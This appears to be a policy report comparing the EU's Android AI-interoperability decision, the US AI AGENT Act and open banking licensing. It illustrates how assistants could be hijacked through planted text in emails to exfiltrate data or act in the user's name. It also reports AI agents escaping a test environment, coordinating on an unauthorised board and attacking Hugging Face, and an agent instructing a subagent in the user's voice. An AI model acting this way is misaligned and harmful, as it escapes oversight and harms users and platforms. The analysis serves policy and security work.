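The Digital Markets Act (DMA) is an EU law for gatekeepers, the platform companies that the European Commission has designated because many businesses depend on them to reach users. Article 6(7) requires gatekeepers with operating systems to give other companies free and effective access to the hardware and software features that their own services use. Google has had to comply for Android since March 2024. About 60% of European mobile users have an Android device, according to the Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*.

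Access to the phone matters more than access to any one shop, because a shopper can open a second grocer's website in a minute but won't buy a second phone to try another assistant. The economics think tank Bruegel (2026) points out that people generally carry only one mobile device, so an AI company whose assistant can't work properly on that device can't reach them.

The article makes an exception for "strictly necessary and proportionate" measures that a gatekeeper takes to protect the integrity of its operating system, virtual assistant or other features, provided it justifies them. This resembles the proportionality test, with the burden of proof on the platform.

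Integrity is narrower than security. In a March 2025 decision about headphones, smartwatches and other devices that connect to iPhones, the Commission concluded that legislators had considered cybersecurity and data protection as grounds for restricting access but settled on integrity alone. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), the Commission also told Apple that it couldn't restrict other companies merely because it didn't trust them, since no outsider can verify trust. On that reading, an assistant that corrupts system settings threatens the phone's integrity, while one that leaks emails may be a matter for data protection law.

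The July order is a specification decision, which spells out what a gatekeeper must do to comply. The European Commission's *Consultation on the proposed measures for interoperability with Google Android* explains that the Commission has six months to adopt one and must first publish a draft for comment. The decision is binding, but it doesn't find that Google broke the law and can't impose a fine, according to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026). If Google ignored it, the Commission could open a separate case. Fines under the DMA can reach 10% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, or 20% for repeated infringements.

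### The Android functions and their risks

The April draft listed 13 functions. The Commission counts 11 in the final decision and Wolters Kluwer counts 12, probably because they label them differently. The draft treated access to Google's own apps, such as Gmail and Calendar, as a separate function. Wolters Kluwer still does, while the Commission now includes it under structured integration. The final decision drops one function from the draft, which would have let any app contribute to the phone's proactive suggestions, but rival assistants will still be able to make their own suggestions.

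The table uses the Commission's list, and the attacks are illustrations. The attacker could be a developer who built a malicious assistant or a criminal who used planted text to hijack a legitimate one.

| Function | What the assistant can do | What an attacker could do | Certificate allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long press on the home button | Open over the current screen and use what is on it | Copy a bank balance or private message | No |
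| Wake word | Respond to a spoken phrase, even with the display off | Record a conversation after a false trigger | No |
| Central access to app data | Search data that apps have stored on the phone and agreed to share | Look through many apps at once for passport numbers | Yes |
| Context-aware intelligence | Use location and screen contents to offer unprompted help | Track the user and suggest a fake payment page | Yes |
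| Ambient data | Receive live input from the microphone, camera and screen | Listen to her or watch her | No |
| Structured integration | Do tasks that other apps offer, such as sending a message | Write to her contacts in her name | Yes |
| Screen automation | Operate other apps in a separate virtual window | Place orders while she does something else | Yes |
| System integration | Change settings | Silence the phone so that she misses a fraud alert | Yes |
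| Google's on-device models | Use the AI models built into Android | Sort stolen data without sending it to a server | No |
| The assistant's own on-device models | Install models and share them with other apps | Supply a tampered model to those apps | No |
| Background execution | Keep working when the app is not in view | Continue any of these attacks for longer | No |

The functions are more dangerous together. An assistant with structured integration and screen automation could read a malicious email, find a document in another app and send that document to a stranger. The user has to consent before an assistant can use a function, but that protection weakens when users tire of repeated requests and approve them without checking.

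The decision also affects the companies whose apps an assistant operates. Under structured integration, an app's developer chooses which tasks to make available. The Commission's description of screen automation mentions the user's consent but not the developer's. An assistant could fill a basket in a supermarket's app by imitating taps, much as browser agents do on websites. But the decision is addressed to Google, so it doesn't settle whether the supermarket may block the assistant.

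### What changed between April and July

The April draft would have opened all the functions without a certification scheme. The final version lets Google restrict five of them, and Wolters Kluwer observes that these are almost exactly the ones most valuable to a competitor. A rival's agent without a certificate can still respond to its own wake word, but it may not be able to carry out tasks such as ordering a taxi.

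The final version also extends Google's deadlines from early 2027 to the release of Android 18, or 1 August 2027 at the latest. Google has until the release of Android 19, or 1 August 2028 at the latest, to let several assistants listen for their own wake words at the same time.

Other changes make it harder to check whether Google has complied. The draft required Google to open particular APIs, for example to register the sound of a new wake word. The final text more often describes a result, such as the ability to register that sound, and lets Google choose the method. Outside developers can test a documented API themselves, but to check a result, the Commission has to compare how rival assistants and Gemini perform in practice. Describing results also has an advantage, because an order tied to particular APIs could soon be out of date.

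Google also has to publish less. The draft required public versions of all its progress reports. Now only the final report on each function automatically needs one, and Google has to publish versions of the others only if the Commission asks. Wolters Kluwer compares the draft's approach to a fire alarm, because rivals could read the reports and complain if something was wrong. It compares the final approach to a police patrol, because the regulator has to find problems itself. The patrol approach costs more and misses more problems.

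The Commission has explained the certification scheme only briefly. It cites "exceptional circumstances" and the sensitive nature of some functions, and says the final measures take account of comments from Google and others. It had not published its full reasoning when the measures came out.

Wolters Kluwer sees a "blatant contradiction" with the Apple decision, in which the Commission refused to let a gatekeeper choose who benefits from Article 6(7). It suggests that the Commission probably regards AI agents as a different kind of risk from connected devices. That would be a good reason to treat them differently, because an agent can read a malicious email and then open a banking app, while headphones can't. But it is a stronger justification for testing the assistant than for judging whether its developer is reputable. Judging the developer comes close to the subjective trust that the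 Commission rejected in Apple's case.

### How certification will work

Google must publish draft terms by 1 February 2027 for the Commission and other companies to comment on, and final terms by 1 May. It must accept applications from that day and finish each assessment within four weeks. The first applicants could have an answer by the end of May, about two months before the functions have to open. Services that don't use AI can apply through a separate process.

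Wolters Kluwer describes three kinds of criteria:

- **What the assistant can do.** It needs "advanced reasoning capabilities" that let it interpret and act on what a user wants.
- **How well it resists attack.** It must be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks", which presumably include prompt injection.
- **How its developer behaves.** The developer must keep up with new AI vulnerabilities and have processes for monitoring the assistant's resilience.

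Requiring advanced reasoning has little to do with safety. An assistant that only reorders groceries from a fixed list might lack advanced reasoning and be safer for that reason. Google could reasonably limit screen automation to apps that really are assistants, but testing their reasoning ability is a poor way to identify them.

Access to the functions is free, and Google may not add commercial conditions. Google also has to provide documentation, technical help and a way to test. Developers still have to pay for their own security testing and for staff to monitor new threats, so certification isn't free. The Commission's summary doesn't specify who pays when an outside certifier does the assessment.

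Several rules are meant to stop Google from favouring Gemini. The conditions must be objective and non-discriminatory, and rivals must get access that works as well as Gemini's, without needless extra steps. Google can't reserve a function for the user's default assistant. When Gemini gains a new capability within one of the 11 functions, rivals must be able to use it at the same time.

However, the Commission's summary doesn't require Gemini itself to pass the certification, which is a serious gap. If Gemini took the same hijacking test and Google published the result, everyone could see whether the pass mark was reasonable.

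### Google's security case

Android normally confines each app to a sandbox, where it can't reach other apps' data. *Balancing Interoperability and Security in the Age of AI* (Kleidermacher and Liderman, 2026), by two of Google's Android security executives, argues that ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity already serve tens of millions of people from inside their sandboxes. Phone makers can offer deeper access to AI companies they have vetted. In Google's view, the order replaces that vetting with weaker protection before anyone has settled how to secure agents.

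The general risk is real, because a hijacked agent could do far more harm with access to every app on a phone. Some of Google's other evidence is less relevant. Kleidermacher and Liderman cite $442 billion in annual losses to scams, but that figure doesn't measure how much opening Android would add.

The platform's own assistant can pose the risk too. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, now an old model, did worst in the contest reported by Dziemian and colleagues, which is a reason to test everyone's assistant. Under the existing vetting system, a small developer also has to find a phone maker that wants a partnership.

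Google's most convincing objection is that any app could seek access to ambient data from the microphone, camera and screen without a certificate. Kleidermacher and Liderman warn of "continuous, hidden background access". The Commission says rivals will get these inputs under the same conditions for user consent and awareness as Google, so access shouldn't be hidden if those conditions work. But it is odd that an assistant may need a certificate to use screen contents for suggestions but not to receive the live screen. The Commission may have reasoned that ordinary apps can already ask for the microphone and camera. Apple (2026) also raised concerns about accidental and unauthorised audio recording in its comments on the April draft.

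Google also objects to the requirement that users be able to bypass certification and give any app a restricted function, such as screen automation. Scammers already talk people into changing their phone settings, and they would certainly try to get people to use the bypass. But the bypass is also the best protection against unfair refusals, because users can still choose an uncertified assistant. A waiting period before the bypass took effect would make it harder for a scammer on the phone to exploit, though Google and the Commission would have to agree that the delay was not needless friction.

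Kleidermacher and Liderman also make a weaker complaint, that outside certifiers could admit an assistant "without any oversight by Google or device manufacturers". According to Wolters Kluwer, Google approves the certifiers and can revoke any certificate, so it would have plenty of influence even if it had no say in an individual approval.

Twelve security specialists signed Google's post. They supported its call for the Commission to consult people like them, which doesn't mean they endorsed every objection in it. At least three work for companies that test or certify products, so they know the subject well but could also gain business from a demanding scheme.

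### What critics and the Commission replied

Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition chief, rejected Google's warnings the day after the decision and said consumers could be "absolutely reassured" about the privacy of data they share (Hirst, 2026, *Consumers need not fear Google's DMA privacy claims, EU's Ribera says*). That assurance is too strong for technology that nobody has yet built or tested. The Commission's better argument is that the law still allows Google to take proportionate measures to protect Android, and that EU rules on data protection and cybersecurity continue to apply.

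One source of the dispute is the Cyber Resilience Act, which requires makers of digital products to design them securely and limit their exposure to attack. DEKRA, a testing company that Google quotes, sees a direct conflict between these requirements and an order to open powerful functions to outsiders. EPICENTER's *The DMA Compliance Trap* (2026) proposed a compromise that would give every app ordinary access but require certification under the Act for deep access to the system. The July decision has a similar structure, but Google writes the criteria.

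ITIF (2026), a US think tank, argues that lawmakers should settle such questions openly instead of leaving them to a broad reading of existing law. But the exception in Article 6(7) names virtual assistants, so legislators evidently considered them, even if they didn't foresee assistants that could operate a whole phone.

### How much discretion Google has

The limits on Google vary considerably from one power to another. This comparison relies on the Commission's summary and Wolters Kluwer's reading of the measures.

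| What Google decides | Limit on Google | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Which functions need a certificate | Only the five on the list | Little |
| How fast to assess an application | Four weeks | How fast to retest an updated assistant |
| Commercial terms | Free access and no commercial conditions | Who pays outside certifiers |
| The pass mark | Precise, objective criteria, after consultation | What "adequately hardened" means |
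| Whether to suspend an assistant | A "consistent body of evidence" of serious, immediate harm | How strong the evidence must be |
| Who hears appeals | An appeal body must exist | How independent it is, since Google appoints it |

Google has little freedom over timing and price, but much more over technical judgements. It can't demand a share of an assistant's revenue or leave an application unanswered for a year, which are two of the easiest ways to exclude a rival. But "adequately hardened" could mean resisting 90% of attacks or 99.9%, and as the economic model of certification showed, a standard that is too strict can work as a ban.

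The power to suspend may matter even more. Google needs to be able to stop a hijacked assistant quickly, but it also decides whether its own evidence justifies the suspension. Wolters Kluwer compares this power to Play Protect, Google's system for disabling harmful Android apps, and says that system has a record of false alarms. An assistant suspended for a month could lose many users to Gemini even if its developer later won an appeal.

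The Commission can still narrow this discretion when it comments on the draft terms in February. It could ask Google to publish the full conditions of the hijacking test and to accept any assistant that does at least as well as Gemini. It could also require Google to give a suspended developer the evidence for the suspension within a few days. Google has to report regularly to the Commission over the next two years, but an unfairly rejected start-up may go out of business before an investigation can help it.

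### Google's appeal and Apple's refusal

Google has challenged the decision at the EU's General Court, along with a separate order to share search data. It argues that the orders would weaken privacy safeguards and create security risks, according to Telecompaper's *Google appeals EU orders on AI access and search data*. The press reported the appeal on 29 September 2026, and the court does not seem to have ruled. An appeal doesn't suspend an EU decision unless the court orders a suspension, so Google still has to publish its draft terms by 1 February.

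Apple has avoided opening the equivalent functions by keeping its new assistant off iPhones and iPads in the EU. In June, Apple said in *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) that the Commission's reading of the law would give any assistant almost unlimited access to a user's device. Apple had proposed an intermediary called Trusted System Agent, through which rivals could reach the same features as Siri AI, and wanted 18 months to introduce it gradually while Siri AI was already available. A Commission spokesperson called this a request for an exemption that would deny other assistants an equal chance (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026). An intermediary could be a sensible way to enforce limits on what assistants do, but a long head start for Siri AI would be a commercial advantage as well as a security precaution. Apple could fairly reply that Google received more than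 12 months, during which Gemini keeps its privileged access, although Gemini was already on Android phones when the case began. Apple did offer Siri AI to Europeans on Macs, and the DMA's interoperability duty covers only its iPhone and iPad systems. In October, the Bloomberg journalist Mark Gurman thought the best case was a further delay of about five months (van Genabith, *Siri AI noch mindestens fünf Monate nicht in Europa*, 2026). By 2 November, mobiFlip's *Apple und Siri AI in der EU* (2026) reported a more optimistic outlook.

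## Could a public register and independent certifiers decide instead?

In Europe, Google will write the test that rival assistants must pass. A US Senate bill, the AI AGENT Act (S. 5051), would instead have a public agency register agents and let independent certifiers assess them. Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, introduced it on 21 July 2026. The bill would give Americans a right to send an agent that a large platform must admit, which the Perplexity ruling did not do. But platforms would still set the security standards for entry and make the first decision on whether an agent meets them.

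Warner had published a discussion draft, the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), on 29 June to collect comments. It sets out the thresholds and deadlines. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) finds the same main parts in the introduced bill: a right to delegate, access duties for platforms, duties for agents, and registration with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). According to the U.S. Senate record, the introduced bill is 25 pages long, like the draft, and refers to the same other laws. It is therefore unlikely to differ much from the draft, though individual figures may differ.

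### The ACCESS Act

Warner has proposed something similar since 2019. His ACCESS Act, which Congress never passed, would have required the largest communications platforms to let users move their data to competitors, message people on other services, and appoint an outside agent to manage their accounts. In *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, Rutgers law professor Goodman (2026) traces the idea to 1968, when the US communications regulator ruled that telephone customers could attach other companies' devices to the network.

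The most recent version, the U.S. Senate's *ACCESS Act of 2025* (2025), already required agents to register with the FTC and forbade them to benefit at the user's expense. It covered platforms that earn money from user data and have more than 100 million monthly users in the US. The AI AGENT Act adds certifiers and a specific right of appeal for refused agents, lowers the threshold to 50 million, and extends coverage to shopping, personal finance and AI services.

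The new draft also moves a legal advantage from platforms to agents. Under the ACCESS Act, a platform that used an open technical standard could rely on a presumption that its access terms were fair. The AI AGENT draft drops that presumption and creates one for certified agents.

### The right to send an agent

The draft lets a user appoint one or more "custodial user agents", meaning software that she has expressly authorised to deal with a platform for her, within limits and until she revokes permission. The agent could manage her purchases, posts and account settings "on the same terms as a user", with no greater rights than she has.

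A platform is large enough if it had more than 50 million American customers or subscribers in any month of the past year. A shop that passes 50 million customers only in December would have to admit agents for most of the following year. A regional grocer below the threshold could keep its ban on agents. Because the draft includes AI services, a chatbot with enough American customers would also have to admit other companies' agents.

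The platform has to maintain an interface for agents, document it, and give reasonable notice of changes. It breaks the law if it changes the interface to shut agents out unreasonably, or if a change has substantially that effect. Davis Wright Tremaine describes the interface as a separate "door" for agents and notes that the bill doesn't address agents that control a user's browser. Perplexity might therefore have to rebuild Comet's agent to benefit. The interface would at least let stores give agents narrower permissions than their websites can.

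The draft bill would let platforms charge for heavy use. The Office of Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* gives the example of an agent that checks a product's price thousands of times an hour. The fee would have to be reasonably proportional to the cost, complexity and risk of providing access, and the agent's provider could ask the FTC to review it. Such a review would have helped in the WhatsApp dispute, where nobody published figures comparing Meta's fee with its costs. But the draft doesn't define cost, so a shop might try to count lost advertising revenue. The shop could also cite risk to charge more for an agent it distrusts.

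The draft would require a platform that has its own agent to offer competing agents a functionally equivalent interface. Goodman reads it as also requiring the in-house agent to be loyal to the user, so Amazon would have to ensure that Alexa served the shopper's interests. That seems to be the intention, but a shop could argue that its built-in assistant is a feature of the shop and not an agent that "interacts" with it. The FTC may write special terms for in-house agents, but it doesn't have to. No clause clearly requires the in-house agent to pass the security tests that the platform sets for outside agents, a gap also found in Google's scheme.

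### What an agent would owe its user

The draft's duties cover most of the safety requirements that a shopper would want:

- The agent must protect her data and use it only for the job she delegated. Advertising, profiling and sale are forbidden.
- It may not benefit itself at her expense, cause her reasonably foreseeable harm, or act against her directions or reasonable expectations.
- It must take the care that an ordinarily prudent person would take.
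- It must keep real-time records of its actions and show them to her on request.
- It may not pass her authority to another company's agent unless she specifically agrees and that agent owes her the same duties.

An agent would break the second duty if it bought an item for $450 because of a deal with the seller when the same item was available for $425. But commissions would still be legal. Warner's office mentions affiliate links as a possible business model as long as the agent puts the user first, so Meta could probably take its planned cut of Muse's sales.

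Users can't waive any of these duties. This is stricter than the proposal by Genasci Smith and colleagues, which would let a user agree to other uses of her data. The ban on waivers protects people who approve every prompt, but it also stops someone from knowingly trading her shopping history for a free agent.

Two of the duties have gaps. A user may tell the agent to delete its records, which protects her privacy but could destroy evidence she needs in a later dispute. The rule on passing authority seems to apply only to agents run by another company. It would not have covered the case where Anthropic's Fable 5.1 gave its own subagent instructions in the user's voice, although the general duty to follow the user's directions might have.

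### Registration before anyone has tested the agent

A provider must register with the FTC before its agent uses a platform's interface. The FTC may allow self-attestation, where the provider vouches for its own compliance. The FTC or a certifier then has 180 days to evaluate the registration.

No clause requires the agent to wait for that evaluation. An agent could therefore shop for six months with only its provider's assurances, while listed in what Warner's office calls a registry of "trusted, secure AI agents". If the FTC made agents wait, a safe agent could be delayed by six months.

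Warner's office says registration would keep out malicious apps like the personality quiz that collected Facebook users' data for the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. Self-attestation would do little to stop a developer who is willing to lie. It would work better on identifiable companies with a reputation to protect, because the FTC could punish them for a false statement. A sensible compromise would be to accept self-attestation for agents that only read prices and require a test before an agent can spend money. The draft permits this because it lets the FTC set special terms for sensitive commercial settings.

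### Who pays the certifiers?

The FTC may recognise independent certification bodies, which must publish standards at least as strict as the draft's duties and reassess agents periodically. If an agent has a certificate in good standing, the FTC presumes that it complies with its duties unless someone proves otherwise.

Under the draft's independence test, a certifier can't be owned or controlled by any single platform or agent provider, or get most of its revenue from one. This stops Amazon from setting up its own certifier. But a certifier would still pass if it got 49% of its revenue from a single platform, or 90% from three agent companies it assesses, with 30% coming from each.

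If there are several certifiers, providers can choose the most lenient. TRUSTe's failures in website privacy show this is a realistic concern. The draft requires certifiers to publish their standards but not their test results, and it has no procedure for withdrawing recognition from a bad certifier. The FTC could fix both problems in its regulations. It could also assign certifiers to providers at random, so that a certifier doesn't lose business by failing an agent.

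### Why a certified agent can still be refused

The presumption covers only the duties an agent owes its user, not the platform's own security standards, so a platform can still refuse a registered and certified agent.

Platforms must set privacy and security standards where these are reasonably necessary to address a threat to the platform or to user data. They have to follow industry best practice and file the standards with the FTC, which publishes them. The FTC doesn't have to approve them first.

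There are good reasons to leave some of this power with platforms. A store sees attacks as they happen and may need to block an agent within minutes, while a certifier may review the agent once a year. Platforms also face different threats, and a bank needs stricter rules than a store. The disadvantage is that an agent may have to meet a certifier's standards and then a different set at every large platform.

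Publishing the reasons for refusals should help expose pretexts. A platform that refuses an agent under its standards has to report its reasons to the FTC, and the public can read the report once personal and commercially sensitive details have been removed. If nine shops admit an agent and a tenth refuses it, people can compare the tenth shop's standards with the others'. At present, shoppers who send Muse to Amazon get little more than a popup about the Conditions of Use.

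However, these safeguards apply only to refusals under the filed standards. A separate clause of the draft lets platforms exclude an agent that "repeatedly facilitates fraudulent or malicious activity". A platform that relies on this clause doesn't have to report its decision, give reasons or allow time for a fix. The provider can't use the special appeal, though it could still file a general complaint. A platform that wanted to avoid scrutiny might describe a few hijackings as repeated malicious activity.

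### One refused agent, day by day

Suppose a start-up has registered its grocery agent. A supermarket chain with 60 million customers refuses the agent on 1 September because it failed a hijacking test. The last row of the table is based on the assumption that the FTC takes 180 days to decide the appeal, the same amount of time the draft allows for evaluating a registration.

| Day | What happens | Can the agent shop there? | Deadline in the draft |
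|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The supermarket refuses the agent, notifies the start-up and reports to the FTC | No | None for the notice or the report |
| 1–14 | The start-up fixes the agent and offers proof | Only once it can show that it meets the standard | 14 days for the fix |
| 15 | The supermarket rejects the proof and the start-up appeals | No | None for filing an appeal |
| 16–194 | The FTC considers the appeal | No | None for a decision |
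| 195 | The FTC decides, in mid-March | Yes, if the FTC grants access | None |

The start-up would miss the whole Christmas season. Appealing on the first day instead of the fifteenth would save only two weeks. Meta could survive a delay this long, but a small company might run out of money.

The 14-day period is in brackets in the draft, which usually means the drafters haven't settled the figure. It offers modest protection in any case. The agent stays out while its provider works on the fix, and the draft doesn't specify who decides whether the fix is good enough, so the supermarket would presumably judge it first. Two weeks may also be too short to change a model's behaviour and repeat thousands of attacks, though it might be enough to add a spending cap.

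*A Framework for America's AI Future* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026) promises regulation "swift enough to approve innovative user services". An appeal without a deadline doesn't fit that promise. Google, by comparison, must assess each application within four weeks. A law could require the FTC to decide within, say, 30 days, and the agent could have limited access in the meantime. For example, the supermarket might let it compare prices and fill a basket but make the customer check out herself.

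### The standard of review on appeal

The FTC may overturn a refusal if it was "arbitrary, capricious, or not supported by the information" that the platform submitted. American courts use similar words when they review government agencies' decisions. They generally ask whether the agency had a reasoned basis for its decision, not whether they would have made the same one.

Courts defer to agencies partly because agencies know their field and aren't supposed to profit from the outcome. Deferring to the supermarket makes much less sense because, although it also knows its field, it may have its own assistant to promote.

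Suppose the supermarket's standard lets attackers succeed in at most 1% of attempts, and they hijack the start-up's agent in 3%. The supermarket can give a reason and evidence for its refusal, so it would probably win the appeal, even if attackers hijack its own assistant in 4% of attempts. To raise that comparison, the start-up might have to file a separate complaint that the standard is discriminatory or stricter than necessary.

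The appeal would still catch the worst refusals. A platform couldn't refuse an agent without any evidence, and evidence as thin as Amazon's against Comet might not be enough. But even when the FTC finds a refusal arbitrary, the draft allows the agency to grant access but doesn't require it to.

Oddly, providers get a better review when they challenge a fee than when they challenge an exclusion. The FTC looks at whether a challenged fee is reasonable. The same test would suit security refusals, and the platform would have to show that its own agent meets the standard or poses less risk.

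### Is the FTC independent and large enough?

Goodman doubts that the FTC is independent enough to run the register. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court upheld the president's power to fire the commissioners of independent agencies. A president could therefore press the FTC to remove a disfavoured company's agent from the register, or to delay the company's appeal. This matters more for a register than for ordinary enforcement, because an agent that isn't registered has no right of access.

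Independent certifiers offer only partial protection, because the FTC chooses which ones to recognise and can decide that someone has rebutted the presumption. Published reasons and a quick route to court would help more.

The draft would also give the agency a lot of work without providing any extra money for it. Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, the agency would have to write rules for verifying agents' requests and set up a working group with other agencies. Full regulations would be due within a year. It would then have to evaluate registrations, recognise certifiers, review fees, decide appeals, handle complaints and check that platforms and agents comply.

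The law would take effect after a year even if the FTC hadn't finished its regulations, but this is weak protection against FTC inaction. Platforms would be allowed to refuse unregistered agents, so if the FTC never opened the register, they could refuse every agent.

### People who run their own agents

The draft treats a user who runs an agent for herself as a provider. She would have to register with the FTC and take reasonable measures to ensure that her agent complies with duties that benefit only her.

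If 100,000 people ran their own agents, the FTC and the certifiers would have to evaluate more than 550 registrations a day to finish within 180 days. Registration would also give a government agency a list of people who chose to run an agent at home, many of them probably for privacy. They are the most likely to use the kind of agent advocate that Kapoor and colleagues favour.

Platforms still have a legitimate interest in such agents, because an agent that a hobbyist has modified can be hijacked like any other. A better rule would let a developer or volunteer group certify a software package once. Anyone who ran an unmodified copy could then rely on that certificate without registering personally.

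### Duties that nobody can fully audit

Goodman's most serious criticism is that the technology for checking agents' behaviour doesn't exist yet. Investigators can't rely on an agent's own explanation of its actions, and they may be unable to trace a bad result to one agent when several work together. She sees the release of a discussion draft as a tacit admission that the technology is missing. Warner introduced the bill eight days after her article appeared.

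This criticism applies less to some duties than to others. The draft requires records of what an agent did, not why it did it, and ordinary software can already keep such records. Revocation and spending limits are also easy to test.

Loyalty is much harder. Goodman points out that shoppers weigh price and quality against status, ethics and taste, and that an agent may have to guess at these preferences. If it picks an expensive fair-trade coffee, it may have misjudged what the user cares about, or its provider may be earning a commission. Telling the two apart requires records of commissions and of the offers the agent rejected, which the draft doesn't clearly require providers to keep.

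Goodman thinks the bill can go ahead before these problems are solved, because a legal requirement can push companies to develop better auditing if a capable institution supports it. That is plausible for records and access controls, which mostly need agreement on technical standards, a job the bill gives to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It is less convincing for loyalty, because a presumption of compliance could protect a disloyal provider even if the certifier never examined the provider's commissions.

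The bill also has no rule for sharing losses when an authorised agent makes a mistake, leaving such questions to existing law. Davis Wright Tremaine give the example of a user who asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets a much more expensive room than she expected. The bill's working group has to propose ways to protect businesses and the government, but not users, from harm caused by fraud, misuse and mistakes by agents.

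Fines would partly make up for this, because the FTC would count each affected user as a separate violation. Suppose a provider neglected security and 180,000 users had their agents hijacked in a year, as in the earlier illustration. A fine of $100 per user would total $18 million, which is 25 times what the provider would pay if one in ten of those users recovered a $40 loss. A fine gives the provider a reason to prevent attacks, though it doesn't by itself repay anyone.

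### The Hugging Face incident

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, announced that a swarm of AI agents had broken into part of its systems. OpenAI reported on 21 July, the day Warner introduced his bill, that the agents were its own and had escaped from a test environment meant to be isolated. Davis Wright Tremaine cite an investigation by the AI evaluation group METR, which found that more than 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them carried out the attack.

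According to Davis Wright Tremaine, Warner cited the incident when he presented the bill, but it doesn't appear in his prepared speech or in his office's announcement, *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026). The law firm sees the incident as support for the bill's provisions on security, records and revocation.

The incident is weak evidence for a register of consumer agents. No user had sent these agents, and they broke in instead of asking for access, so a registration requirement wouldn't have stopped them. Warner announced another bill the same day that would require testing of advanced models before release. That bill addresses this kind of danger more directly, although these agents escaped during testing. The incident does show that agents can coordinate on a large scale, so platforms could fairly argue that any interface they are required to open needs rate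 limits and a quick way to shut it off.

### Opposition and prospects

The technology industry has fought similar legislation for years. Senators Chuck Grassley, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, have revived a bill to stop large platforms from discriminating against outside services. The Miami Herald reports that earlier versions failed amid strong industry opposition, and that technology groups publicly opposed the new one before it was officially announced. They argued that it would hurt consumers and single out successful companies.

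Platforms could make the same arguments against the AI AGENT Act, and their security case would be stronger than it was against the older bill, because agents can be hijacked. Agent companies have reasons to object too. Davis Wright Tremaine expect the limits on user data to push providers away from advertising and towards subscriptions or flat fees. A company like Meta would gain access to Amazon for Muse but would have to open its own large platforms to rivals' agents.

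The AI AGENT Act went to the Senate Commerce Committee and doesn't seem to have moved since. The committee can agree on AI legislation about children. Its *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation* lists bills on chatbots and AI toys that it approved by voice vote in a single session, but the AI AGENT Act was not among them.

Warner is also the only listed sponsor. Republicans have backed the basic idea before, though not yet in this form. The 2023 version of the ACCESS Act, the U.S. Senate's *To promote competition and reduce consumer switching costs* (2023), had four co-sponsors, including the Republicans Lindsey Graham and Josh Hawley. Hawley also supported the 2025 version.

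The immediate obstacle is that the bill will lapse if it hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. A senator would then have to introduce it again. The bill would need support from both parties whoever controls the committees after the November 2026 elections, because most Senate legislation needs 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. President Trump could also veto it.

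## What has open banking shown about licensing third parties?

European banks have operated under a similar arrangement, known as open banking, since 2018. A bank must give an outside firm access to a customer's account if the customer has authorised it, and a public regulator rather than the bank decides whether the firm is fit. Licensing mostly settled which firms could get access, but banks still found ways to make that access slow and annoying. A US rule would require banks to give access without requiring the outside firms to be licensed, but a court has frozen it.

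### How the EU licence works

The EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2) covers two main services. An account information service reads a customer's balances and transactions, for example to show them in a budgeting app. A payment initiation service starts a transfer from the customer's account, so she can pay a shop without a card.

A firm applies to the financial regulator in its home country and describes its management, security and plans for handling incidents. It needs insurance or a similar guarantee, and a firm that initiates payments also needs at least €50,000 in capital. The regulator has three months to decide on a complete application. If approved, the firm can use its licence across the EU.

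The firm also gets a digital certificate that names its regulator and states its licence number and permitted services. Suppose a shopper pays a grocer €112 through a licensed firm:

1. The firm connects to her bank with its certificate, and the bank's software checks that the firm may initiate payments.
2. The bank asks her to prove who she is with two of three things: something she knows, such as a password; something she has, such as her phone; or something she is, such as a fingerprint. PSD2 calls this strong customer authentication.
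3. She approves €112 to that grocer. The resulting code works only for that amount and that recipient, so a thief who changes either one can't use it.
4. The bank sends the money.

The bank can't require a contract with the firm before giving it access, so it can't use one to demand a share of the revenue. It may refuse access only for "objectively justified and duly evidenced reasons" relating to unauthorised or fraudulent access by that firm, so a general worry about outside firms isn't enough. When it refuses, it must normally tell the customer, and it must report the incident to the regulator immediately.

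If a customer says she never approved a payment, her bank normally has to refund her by the end of the next business day, so she doesn't have to work out which company made the mistake. If the payment firm was at fault, it then compensates the bank, which is one reason it needs insurance. Users of AI agents in the US have no such clear way to get their money back.

### A second way in when the interface fails

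Most banks meet their duty with a dedicated interface, an API built for licensed firms. It has to be as available and fast as the bank's own online service. If five requests in a row get no answer within 30 seconds, firms may presume the interface has failed. They can then use the customer's ordinary online banking page, as long as they identify themselves.

Banks dislike maintaining this fallback, and a regulator can exempt a bank whose dedicated interface works well, which gives banks a reason to build a good interface. A similar rule for shopping agents would let a store block them from its website only while its API worked properly. At present, a store can block agents without offering them any other access.

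### What the UK added

PSD2 required banks to open customer accounts to third parties but didn't prescribe one technical format, so a firm might have to adapt its software to many interfaces. The UK's competition authority went further in 2017, ordering the nine largest current-account providers to fund a central body, the Open Banking Implementation Entity, and follow its common standards.

The body wrote specifications for the interfaces and ran a directory where banks could look up licensed firms. It also published guidelines for the screens customers see. On a phone, for instance, the payment app should open the bank's app directly, so the customer can use her fingerprint as usual instead of typing a password into a web page.

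The guidelines set a benchmark of 99.5% availability, which allows about 11 hours of downtime a quarter. A shared benchmark makes it harder for a bank to claim that a poor interface is normal.

### Users, fraud and reliability

The UK's open banking body counted more than 200 third-party providers by early 2022. It reported about 10 million active users in July 2024 and 15 million a year later, with 31 million payments in March 2025. Requiring a public licence therefore didn't keep all third parties out. But the figures don't isolate the effect of licensing, because the UK also had common standards and a body pushing nine banks to follow them.

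The European Commission's *Considerations on COM(2023)367* (2023) judged PSD2 largely successful on many of its aims, but found that open banking had fallen short in improving competition and lowering barriers for third parties. It also noted a rise in new types of fraud.

Some evidence suggests that strong authentication reduces fraud. A 2024 report by the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank found that card fraud was about ten times higher when the other party was outside the European Economic Area, where the authentication rules may not apply. Cross-border payments are probably riskier for other reasons too. The comparison also concerns cards, so it is weak evidence on whether licensed firms are safer than unlicensed ones. Complaint counts would be no better a guide unless they separated complaints about banks from complaints about the firms.
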